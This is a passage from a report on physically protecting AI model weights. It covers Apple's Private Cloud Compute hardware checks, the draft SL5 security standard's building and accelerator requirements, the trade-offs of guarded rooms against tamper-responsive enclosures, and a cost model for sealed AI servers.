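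When a server reaches the data centre, Apple validates it again before letting it join the service. Several teams compare data from independent sources, so one dishonest employee would have trouble getting an altered server accepted. An observer from outside the company monitors the process. The announcement doesn't list the individual checks.

A server that passes inspection receives a certificate for keys derived from a unique identifier in its Secure Enclave. An iPhone will not send data to a server without a valid certificate. Apple's inspection covers changes outside the chip, which NVIDIA's attestation doesn't. But the certificate is evidence only of the server's condition on the day of the inspection. If somebody opens the server a year later, the certificate stays valid unless the tamper switch or Apple's staff respond to the intrusion.

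The inspection also depends on the factory having reliable records of what a genuine server looks like. AppleInsider (2026) reported that in May 2026 a ransomware group broke into North American facilities of Foxconn, one of Apple's manufacturers, and obtained schematics of Apple server components. It is unconfirmed whether any cover PCC servers. Such schematics could help an attacker build a replacement board that looks right in an image, though the attacker would still have to get it into a server.

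### What the tamper switch might do

The 2024 announcement doesn't explain what happens when the switch trips, so this report can't confirm the response. The most likely place to find the answer is the detailed security guide that Apple introduced in *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. The table shows how much depends on the switch's response.

| Possible response | What an intruder who lifts the lid might still reach | Closest FIPS 140-3 requirement |
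|---|---|---|
| Records the opening | Everything in the server, until somebody checks the record | Tamper evidence (Level 2) |
| Restarts the server or shuts it down | Long-term keys, but not stored user data | None, because some secrets remain |
| Erases the server's keys | Unencrypted data that has not yet faded from memory | Response at covers and doors (Level 3) |

Restarting a PCC server would make its stored user data unreadable because, according to Apple, the Secure Enclave creates a new random encryption key for the data volume at every restart and never saves it. The identifier behind the server's certificate is part of the chip, so it would probably survive.

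Even if the switch erases keys, the server would need more to reach physical Level 3, including a strong enclosure and resistance to probing through its openings. It would be further still from Level 4, which requires a tamper-detecting envelope, because an attacker who cuts through the side or base of the case may never trip a lid switch.

Apple may also need to open the servers fairly often. Notebookcheck's *Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers may be powered by Apple M5* (2026) describes leaked photographs of a server with removable processor boards and a service diagram taped inside the lid. Nobody has verified the photographs, and they may show a prototype. If the finished servers are similar, technicians can replace a faulty board on site, but Apple has to inspect the server and rearm the switch afterwards, because an authorised repair would otherwise be a good opportunity to install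 an interposer.

### Limiting what one compromised server reveals

In case its inspections miss a compromised server, Apple also tries to prevent the attacker from using that server to target a particular person. It calls this method target diffusion.

The user's device leaves identifying information out of the part of the request used for routing. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is authorised without revealing who sent it. A load balancer, which distributes the work, then selects a small group of servers for the device, and the device encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it.

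An attacker therefore can't steer a chosen person's requests to the compromised server. If PCC had 10,000 servers and spread the work evenly, that server would process about 0.01% of all requests. To get one person's data, an attacker would have to compromise a large part of the system, which Apple would be more likely to notice.

Target diffusion gives model weights no comparable protection. Each server that runs a model needs a copy of the weights, or a large share of them if the model is split between servers. An attacker can target whichever server is easiest to reach, and compromising 0.01% of the servers may be enough to steal the weights. The guarantees in Apple's announcement concern users' data, so a developer mainly worried about model theft could copy the inspections but would need another safeguard against a compromised server that they miss.

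In June 2026, Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centres, where Apple doesn't control the building. These servers use NVIDIA GPUs and Intel CPUs with TDX, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Researchers have defeated TDX and other technologies with cheap memory interposers.

Apple has added two safeguards that should make such attacks less useful. It keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the system, and nobody can remove an entry without detection. It also requires any component that could leak user data to be attested by at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. An attacker who stole an Intel key from a server they had bought would still lack the second vendor's signature.

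Neither safeguard would necessarily stop someone who fitted an interposer to a genuine server already in the ledger. Apple says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone, but the announcement doesn't mention tamper switches on Google's servers. Protection against this attack probably depends largely on who can enter Google's buildings.

### What SL5 requires of the building

Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest of five levels that the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, proposed in 2024 for protecting model weights. These levels are unrelated to the four in FIPS 140-3. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turned SL5 into a first set of requirements. It assumes an attack by one of the world's most capable states, with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years and a budget of up to $1 billion.

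The document is a draft, version 0.1, dated March 2026. A non-profit task force produced it with input from security staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they decided they needed it.

Servers with direct access to the most sensitive weights belong to a Weight Enclave, an isolated network within a single facility. The enclave must be inside a Red Zone, an area built to some of the rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms holding secret material.

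| Part of the facility | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Walls, floor and ceiling | A continuous barrier with no gaps, including where ducts and cables pass through; radio shielding; no windows unless safety codes demand them |
| Entrances | Two interlocking doors, multi-factor authentication and sensors that detect one person following another |
| People | At least two people with the highest clearance present at all times; a continuous escort for everyone else |
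| Alarms | Sensors at every entry point and motion detectors inside; a response within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the material is stored |
| Racks in a Weight Enclave | Shielding that weakens radio emissions by 100 decibels between 1 kHz and 10 GHz |
| Enclave cables that leave the Red Zone | Hardened conduit and alarms |

SL5 requires protected conduit even for cables carrying encrypted traffic, while the government's usual rule requires it only for unencrypted traffic.

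The shielded racks should prevent eavesdropping by a receiver outside the rack, but the draft doesn't require a sensor to detect someone opening them. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet settled whether every rack needs this much shielding, or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

A guarded room responds to intruders much more slowly than an HSM does. IBM's 4770 erases its most sensitive memory in less than a millisecond, while a five-minute response takes more than 300,000 times as long. An intruder might install an interposer in five minutes. The guards would still know that someone had been inside, so the operator could stop using the servers and inspect them. An operator could also connect the room's alarm to the servers so that they erase their keys immediately, but the draft doesn't include this measure.

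### What SL5 requires of accelerators

Besides securing the room, SL5 requires accelerators in a Weight Enclave to have "comprehensive tamper protection" wherever they hold confidential data unencrypted, which includes the processor cores and memory. For an H100, this would cover the HBM. The chipmaker also has to protect the accelerator against tampering during design, manufacture and assembly, because someone who alters a chip at any of these stages could bypass all its other defences.

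The draft is much less definite about how an accelerator should respond when it detects an attack. Each developer chooses the mechanisms based on its own risk assessment, and the response "may include zeroization". SL5 therefore requires tamper protection but not tamper response. A chip that only raised an alarm when it detected a probe could arguably comply, even though the weights in its memory would remain readable.

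Some other requirements have similar gaps. For example, accelerators need a hardware identity key that can prove to a remote customer which chip they are using. The draft gives keys stored in fuses as an example, but a key like the H100's survives tampering, so it can't show that the chip is intact.

Before accepting a delivery, the developer has to test a sample of the accelerators. The tests check that the host computer can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. They don't include drilling into a package or probing it. A separate rule requires physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. An inspection might find an added part, but too late if someone had already copied the weights.

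The draft sets a FIPS 140-3 level only for the encryptors on links between facilities. Each link needs two in series, from different suppliers, and both must reach at least Level 3. The draft sets no comparable test for accelerators.

The wording may be loose partly because nobody sells a suitable chip. Thiergart and colleagues note that the threat models of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks, and they list the availability of better accelerators as an open question. Chipmakers have to include physical protections before they finish a design, so the draft tells developers to raise them early. Until such chips exist, a developer that follows SL5 will depend on the guarded room for most of its protection against physical attack.

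RAND's original recommendation gave the chip a larger role. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), at the top two security levels it calls for TEEs protected against physical attack, once the technology is available. The TEE should also generate and store the key that encrypts the weights, so that a tamper sensor would only need to erase one key.

### The case for guarding the room

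Guards, cameras and locked doors protect all the equipment in a room, including the memory modules, network switches and cables outside the GPU packages. The cost per machine also tends to fall as the room grows, because doubling the room's length and width quadruples its floor area but only doubles the length of wall to monitor.

A technician can repair a server in a guarded room while a second person watches, which is impossible with a sealed module like IBM's. False alarms also do less damage, because a guard can investigate a faulty motion detector without losing any hardware. An operator can therefore make the room's sensors more sensitive than it would risk with a mechanism that destroys accelerators.

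Cooling is also easier in a guarded room. Pipes, ducts and power cables cross the wall of the building, where there is space for barriers and sensors, instead of passing through a mesh a few millimetres from a chip. Enclosures around whole racks have some of this advantage, but a room has far more space, and staff inside it can maintain the pumps.

Above all, a guarded room works with accelerators that a developer can buy now, and it can stay in use when the developer replaces them. SL5 begins with secure construction because it is slow, but the work doesn't depend on a chipmaker's plans.

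These are strong reasons to secure the room first if a developer owns a large data centre and trusts the people who run it. Enclosing each server would add protection, but probably less per dollar than the first set of guards, doors and alarms. The reasons are weaker if the data centre is smaller, someone else owns it, or the developer has less trust in the people who run it.

### Where a guarded room fails

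Guards offer the least protection against people who are authorized to enter. A technician who installs an interposer may look on camera like one replacing a memory module. SL5's rule that two people must be present makes such sabotage harder, because a spy would need an accomplice or an inattentive colleague. If one employee in 1,000 were a spy and the operator paired people at random, about one pair in a million would consist of two spies. But a state that had recruited two employees would try to get them onto the same shift.

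Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private companies can't vet their staff as thoroughly as a government can, and that developers may need official help. A tamper-responsive server would give employees less opportunity to misuse physical access, since even an authorised visitor could not open it without erasing its keys. Developers would still have to trust some people, because somebody has to be able to authorise repairs, and employees with access to the software may be able to copy weights without touching the hardware.

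The problem is more basic when the model owner doesn't trust the operator at all. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe model owners who want to run their models at a cloud provider, or on a customer's premises, without revealing the weights to the provider or the customer. The guards then work for the party the model owner wants to keep out. The model owner can ask for evidence about the building, but that evidence is hard to check from a distance. Under the SL5 draft, the operator's own security chief certifies the facility, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether this provides meaningful assurance.

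Independent inspection helps. Apple has an outside observer for its hardware checks, and the members of Proof of Cloud verify the location of one another's servers. But inspections happen only on particular days, whereas an enclosure like the ENFORCER's can provide evidence at any time that it is intact. The model owner then has to trust the enclosure's manufacturer instead of the operator, which is an improvement only if the manufacturer is more trustworthy or easier to check.

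Guards also offer little protection if a government seizes the site. They will usually obey a court order, and they can't hold off an army. The alarms may alert the owner, but somebody still has to erase the keys, and the people on site may be unwilling or forbidden to do it. If the government keeps the power on, the weights remain in the accelerators' memory while a laboratory prepares to extract them.

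A sealed server would erase its keys when the laboratory tried to open it, even if the owner had lost contact with the site. The government would then have to defeat the enclosure, which Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably do. The enclosure would not help if the government could compel the owner to hand over the weights or the authority to open the server.

Security staff cost almost as much for one server as for thousands. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post occupied takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. SL5's two-person rule doubles this to more than eight. A data centre with 10,000 servers can easily afford this, but a telephone exchange or factory with a single AI server can't. Companies have reason to use such places because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note, running a model closer to its users reduces delays.

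A remote site may also be too far away for guards to arrive within five minutes of an alarm, so a device there often has almost no physical protection unless it protects itself. A compact server with one or two low-power accelerators is also easier to seal and cool than a rack, which makes remote sites a more realistic early use for tamper-responsive enclosures than large data centres.

Hardware also spends time outside secure rooms. New servers travel from the factory, faulty ones may go back for repair, and SL5 requires developers to use encrypted physical media for transfers that exceed a Weight Enclave's limit on outgoing data. Encryption protects the data on a stolen drive as long as the key travels separately. To detect whether anyone has altered a server in transit, Apple arms its tamper switch before the server leaves the factory.

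## What a comparable enclosure would cost for an AI server

No one appears to have published a price for a Level 3 or Level 4 enclosure around AI accelerators, but the prices of related products allow a rough estimate that depends on many assumptions. For an eight-GPU server made in large numbers, the enclosure would add about 5% to the server's price if technicians could open it for repairs, and about 12% if they couldn't. For a run of only 100 servers, it would add a third or more.

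### What sealed devices sell for

Network HSMs at Level 3 cost tens of thousands of dollars. US reseller CDW's product page, *Thales SafeNet Luna Network Hardware Security Modules A790*, listed a price of about $38,800 in December 2025. Another reseller, A5 IT, describes the Luna Network line as certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 3. The other Thales prices in the table come from *Products*, an online catalogue for public-sector buyers in the US.

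| Product | What it is | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Thales Luna Network A790 | Level 3 HSM | $38,786 |
| Thales Luna Network S700 | Level 3 HSM, standard performance | $30,450 |
| Thales ProtectServer toolkit | Software licence for an HSM | $17,220 |
| Thales CipherTrust Manager K470 | Key-management server without an HSM | $49,980 |
| IBM 4770 | Level 4 HSM | Unconfirmed |
| ENFORCER | Server in a Level 4 enclosure | Unconfirmed |

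Level 4 prices are harder to find. IBM's *How to Order* refers 4770 buyers to the company's sales staff. CyberSecTools gives no figure for the ENFORCER, but describes it as "price-competitive with standard enterprise server hardware". If that is true, the enclosure can't cost much more than a few thousand dollars per unit, because the small boards inside are cheaper than a typical enterprise server. But the description reads like the manufacturer's marketing, and a price quote from Private Machines would be much better evidence.

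An HSM's price is a poor guide to the cost of its enclosure. The Thales server without an HSM costs over $19,000 more than the cheaper of the two HSMs, and one software licence costs more than half as much as that HSM. Buyers pay largely for software, support and the engineering of a product that sells in small numbers. They also pay for certification. For example, IBM has submitted the 4770 to NIST under FIPS 140-3 as two separate modules, apparently because the same card runs two different applications.

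Payment terminals show how cheap a mesh can be. Many contain a mesh, a battery and a small memory that loses its keys when someone opens the case, yet a terminal typically sells for a few hundred dollars or less. Manufacturers make millions of them, so the design cost per terminal is very small. Their meshes are small and often weaker than IBM's, but the materials are similar.

The parts for a basic tamper response can also be cheap. TIB's recording of *Booby Trapping Boxes*, a talk at the DEF CON hacking conference, shows how Ladar Levison, who runs the encrypted email service Lavabit, and a colleague modified an ordinary Dell server. They added simple switches, a hobbyist microcontroller and epoxy over the connectors. They wanted Level 4 security at a lower price, but their switches don't form an envelope around the whole case, so the result is closer to the monitored covers of Level 3.

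### Certification fees and delays

NIST's own fees are small. Since January 2025, NIST has charged $17,500 to review a new Level 3 module and $19,000 for Level 4, up from $10,000 for Level 4 in 2020. It charges another $5,500 to review the module's source of random numbers, if the source needs its own validation. If the reports take unusually long to review, NIST can add $4,000 to the module fee and $1,500 to the fee for the random number source. A Level 4 manufacturer would therefore normally pay NIST at most $30,000.

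Laboratories and consultants cost much more. *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* (Menting, 2025), an analysis for the market research firm ABI Research, puts the total cost of an HSM's FIPS 140-3 certification at $200,000 or more. Testing quantum-resistant algorithms can add at least $100,000. These figures don't distinguish between Levels 3 and 4. A Level 4 test on a liquid-cooled server would probably cost more, because the laboratory would have to attack a much larger enclosure and might ruin several samples.

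The time required could matter more than the fees. In July 2025, when modules were waiting almost two years for NIST to begin its review, Menting estimated that the whole process would take 18 to 30 months. The queue has since shortened. *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (Lawlor, 2025), a presentation from a test laboratory, counted 236 modules in NIST's process in September 2025. By 30 November 2026, the number had fallen to 181, according to NIST. Thirteen of the modules NIST named were still waiting for a review to begin, and nine of those had joined the queue within the previous five weeks.

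Individual cases suggest that a manufacturer should still allow many months after the laboratory has finished:

| Module | Time in NIST's process |
|---|---|
| ENFORCER R1 | At least 215 days, ending in May 2021 |
| Intel network module | At least 341 days to May 2026, including 250 waiting for review |
| SafeLogic software module | Submitted on 19 May 2026; NIST was still resolving comments on 30 November |

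The first two come from sec-certs' copies of NIST's list. For the third, Archer expected a certificate before the end of the year (*CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, 2026).

These delays are expensive if an operator waits for the certificate before using the servers. A server that is useful for four years loses a quarter of its working life if it sits idle for one of them. That loss would cost more than an enclosure made in a large production run. An operator would more likely start using the servers during certification and accept that the design might have to change. The operator would also need a certificate that stays valid while the server runs, unlike the ENFORCER R1's.

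### The cost formula

The added cost for each accelerator can be written as:

**Cost per accelerator = (E + Q/V)/n + R + A**

- **E** is the cost of the enclosure hardware for one box.
- **Q** is the one-off cost of design and certification.
- **V** is the number of boxes made.
- **n** is the number of accelerators in each box.
- **R** is the value lost, per accelerator, because failed parts can't be replaced as easily as in an ordinary server.
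- **A** is the expected loss per accelerator from false alarms.

Sellers usually quote prices for large AI servers privately, and current prices are unconfirmed. The estimate assumes $50,000 per accelerator, including its share of the rest of the server. At that price, an eight-GPU server would cost $400,000 and a 72-GPU rack $3.6 million. The estimate also assumes four years of service, close to the upper end of Petrie and Aarne's range for how long older accelerators stay useful at the frontier.

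The enclosure is a Level 4 design that contains a closed coolant loop and surrounds a server with a surface area of about two square metres. Every hardware cost in the next table is an assumption, not a supplier's quotation.

| Part of E | Run of 100 boxes | Run of 10,000 boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh or foil | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Inner and outer metal boxes | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Heat exchanger, pumps and protected openings | $6,000 | $2,000 |
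| Sensors, controller and battery | $1,000 | $500 |
| Assembly and testing | $6,000 | $1,500 |
| **Total** | **$20,000** | **$6,000** |

A US Navy contract gives some indication of Q. *N0001426C1102*, an entry in HigherGov's database of government contracts, records a March 2026 award to Private Machines for a secure AI platform based on the ENFORCER, with anti-tamper protection. The contract is worth up to $3.67 million over four years, although the Navy had committed only about $53,000 by May. HigherGov estimates that the contract would support four full-time staff, or about $230,000 per person per year.

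A 14-kilowatt server is harder to enclose than the small computers Private Machines has enclosed so far, so the estimate assumes ten people working for three years at the same rate, which comes to $6.9 million. Test hardware adds $2.5 million, enough for about six complete servers, and certification adds $600,000, twice Menting's minimum including the new algorithms. Q is then $10 million, the bottom of the range that Petrie and Aarne gave for their development programme, which also included the guarantee processor.

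### A small and a large production run

Spread over 100 servers, the one-off cost of design and certification is $100,000 per server. Adding $20,000 of hardware brings the total to $120,000, or $15,000 for each of the server's eight accelerators. That is 30% of an accelerator's assumed price, excluding the cost of repairs and false alarms.

For 10,000 servers, the one-off cost falls to $1,000 per enclosure. With $6,000 of hardware, the enclosure costs $875 per accelerator, or just under 2% of the accelerator's price. The one-off cost alone drops below 1% of that price at 2,500 servers, or 20,000 accelerators. A single large data centre can use that many, so a frontier developer could justify a custom enclosure. A company with a few dozen servers would need to buy one that someone else had developed.

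V includes only boxes of one design. If the enclosure had to change completely with each generation of accelerators, the manufacturer would pay most of Q again. With a design based on a standard rack or tray size, the manufacturer could keep the mesh, sensors and key storage and change only the internal fittings and cooling. NIST charges between $2,500 and $5,500 for many types of change to an existing module, but a new server might still need a full validation.

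### When a failed accelerator can't be replaced

In an ordinary server, a technician can replace a failed accelerator within days. If the enclosure must stay shut, the owner loses the use of that accelerator for the rest of its expected service life.

Suppose 5% of accelerators die each year. Over four years, almost 20% die, on average about halfway through their service life, so the owner loses roughly 10% of the accelerators' total value. A more exact calculation, which allows for the shrinking number of working accelerators, gives 9.4%, or about $4,700 per accelerator. In the large production run, this is more than five times the cost of the enclosure.

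The real loss would be smaller if the owner of an ordinary server had to buy replacements, because the owner of a sealed server avoids that expense. The loss would be close to the full amount if a warranty provided free replacements that the sealed server couldn't use.

The calculation also assumes that the other seven accelerators keep working and lose no value. If the software needed all eight, the first failure would make the whole server useless. At the same 5% failure rate, the owner would then lose about half of the server's value.

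The best-known public figures on accelerator failures, now old, come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024), which reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 GPUs. It attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to their HBM. If each of those 220 interruptions had meant a dead accelerator, the yearly failure rate would have been about 9%.

That is probably too high, because not every interruption means a part has died. A GPU may work again after a restart, and it can often stop using a small damaged area of its memory. Meta's figures don't show how many GPUs had to be replaced. If only one in five interruptions required a replacement, the yearly rate would be 1.8%. The H100 is also two generations behind Rubin, and newer accelerators could be more or less reliable. Their replacement rates are unconfirmed, although large cloud companies must have this data.

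An enclosure that stays shut would cost about 3.5% of the accelerators' value in lost service at a 1.8% failure rate, and about 16% at a 9% rate. Manufacturers could reduce the loss by running each server under heavy load for a few weeks before sealing it, since electronic parts often fail early.

Failures of network cards and power supplies are easier to handle than failures of accelerators. They caused few of Meta's interruptions, but a failed power supply could disable all eight accelerators in a sealed server. Designers could put the power supplies outside the enclosure, or include two of each part.

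### Spare accelerators

The spare accelerators that Petrie and Aarne suggest would help little in a server with only eight. Reserving one removes 12.5% of capacity from the first day, which is more than the expected loss from failures. Even with that spare, about 44% of servers would lose a second accelerator within four years at a 5% yearly failure rate.

Spares are more practical in a rack. Keeping eight of an NVL72's 72 GPUs in reserve would reduce its capacity by 11%. At a 5% annual failure rate, the spares would run out after about 2.4 years on average. At 1.8%, an average of five GPUs would fail in four years, so eight spares would usually be enough for that period.

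Spare accelerators keep a system running when its software requires a fixed number of them, but they don't reduce the average loss, because the owner pays for them whether or not they are needed. If the software can adapt to a shrinking number, it is cheaper to use every accelerator until it fails.

### Erasing secrets before a repair

An owner could avoid most of this loss if the server could erase its secrets, be repaired at an authorised facility and return to service with a new identity key. IBM could once revive its early cards in much the same way.

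Suppose each repair costs $5,000 more than an ordinary one, for transport, inspection and resealing, and takes the server out of use for a week. If the server costs $400,000 and lasts four years, a week of use is worth about $1,900. At a 5% failure rate, an eight-GPU server would need 1.6 repairs in four years, so R would be about $1,400 per accelerator instead of $4,700.

A rack would need more than 14 such repairs, so it would make sense to open it about once a year and replace several accelerators together. Failed accelerators would be idle for six months on average, which would cost about 2.5% of the rack's total value. If each of three planned openings costs $20,000 and takes the rack out of service for three days, R would be about $2,400 per accelerator.

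An enclosure for a rack would cost slightly less per accelerator than one for a server. If its hardware cost $40,000 and the manufacturer made 1,100 racks, which would hold about as many accelerators as the large run of servers, the enclosure would cost about $680 per accelerator. Repairs would bring this to about $3,100, or 6% of the accelerator's price. Sealing whole racks therefore may not save money, even though it takes far fewer enclosures.

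The owner has to trust the repair facility, so the assumed $5,000 would have to cover a careful inspection, probably with a second person present. An owner worried about well-funded spies might spend considerably more.

### What false alarms would cost

No manufacturer appears to have published a false alarm rate for a Level 4 enclosure around a working server. Levison and his colleague had the most trouble with tilt sensors, because work on one server in a rack can disturb the servers next to it. They also lost the hard drives they had planned to bring to their talk, apparently because they had not tested a switch before installing it.

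The estimate assumes one false alarm per enclosure every 200 years. If an alarm permanently disables the server, as it does with IBM's cards, the owner loses half of the server's value on average. The expected loss over four years is then 1% of the server's value, or $500 per accelerator. If an alarm only erases secrets and triggers an inspection, the expected loss is about $20 per accelerator.

To be reasonably confident of meeting a target of one false alarm in 200 years, a manufacturer would have to run 600 servers for a year without a false alarm. The anti-tamper radio had no false alarms in a ten-day test on one server, but by the same statistical reasoning, the rate could still be 100 a year.

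If each server averaged one false alarm a year, an enclosure that destroys its contents would be unusable, because most servers would disable themselves in the first year. An enclosure that only erased its secrets would add about $3,500 per accelerator over four years. That is still expensive, but the manufacturer would have a chance to correct the sensors without losing the hardware.

### The total, and how much cost is acceptable

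The next table combines these figures for eight-GPU servers, with 5% of accelerators failing each year. "Never opened" means a false alarm destroys the server, while "repairable" means both alarms and repairs only erase its secrets.

| Cost per accelerator | 100 boxes, never opened | 100 boxes, repairable | 10,000 boxes, never opened | 10,000 boxes, repairable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosure hardware | $2,500 | $2,500 | $750 | $750 |
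| Design and certification | $12,500 | $12,500 | $125 | $125 |
| Failed parts and repairs | $4,700 | $1,400 | $4,700 | $1,400 |
| False alarms | $500 | $20 | $500 | $20 |
| **Total** | **$20,200** | **$16,400** | **$6,100** | **$2,300** |
| **Share of accelerator's price** | **40%** | **33%** | **12%** | **4.6%** |

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would accept added costs of 1 to 2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulation requires it, and 20% with support from senior leaders. These guesses give some idea of which designs might be used, though they are not survey results.

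In the large run, the cost of the repairable server is just within the 5% limit, while the one that stays shut would need high-level support. Both versions in the small run are too expensive even with that support. All four cost well above the 1 to 2% that a developer might accept without outside pressure.

The comparison is slightly too harsh, because Petrie and Aarne were thinking about the total cost of a data centre, which also includes the building, power supply and cooling. If servers make up two-thirds of that total, the repairable design adds about 3% instead of 4.6%, and the design that stays shut adds 8%.

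The size of the production run changes the result most. Going from 100 boxes to 10,000 saves about $14,000 per accelerator. For a large run, the failure rate matters most, especially if nobody can open the enclosure:

| Accelerators that die each year | Never opened | Repairable |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 6% | 3% |
| 5% | 12% | 4.6% |
| 9% | 19% | 7% |

By comparison, doubling the cost of the enclosure hardware in the large run would add only 1.5 percentage points, and doubling the design and certification cost would add 0.25 points. A manufacturer planning a large run should therefore be willing to spend more on an enclosure that technicians can open and reseal safely. The most useful missing figure is the number of current accelerators that need replacing each year. A cloud company could publish that figure without revealing anything about its security.
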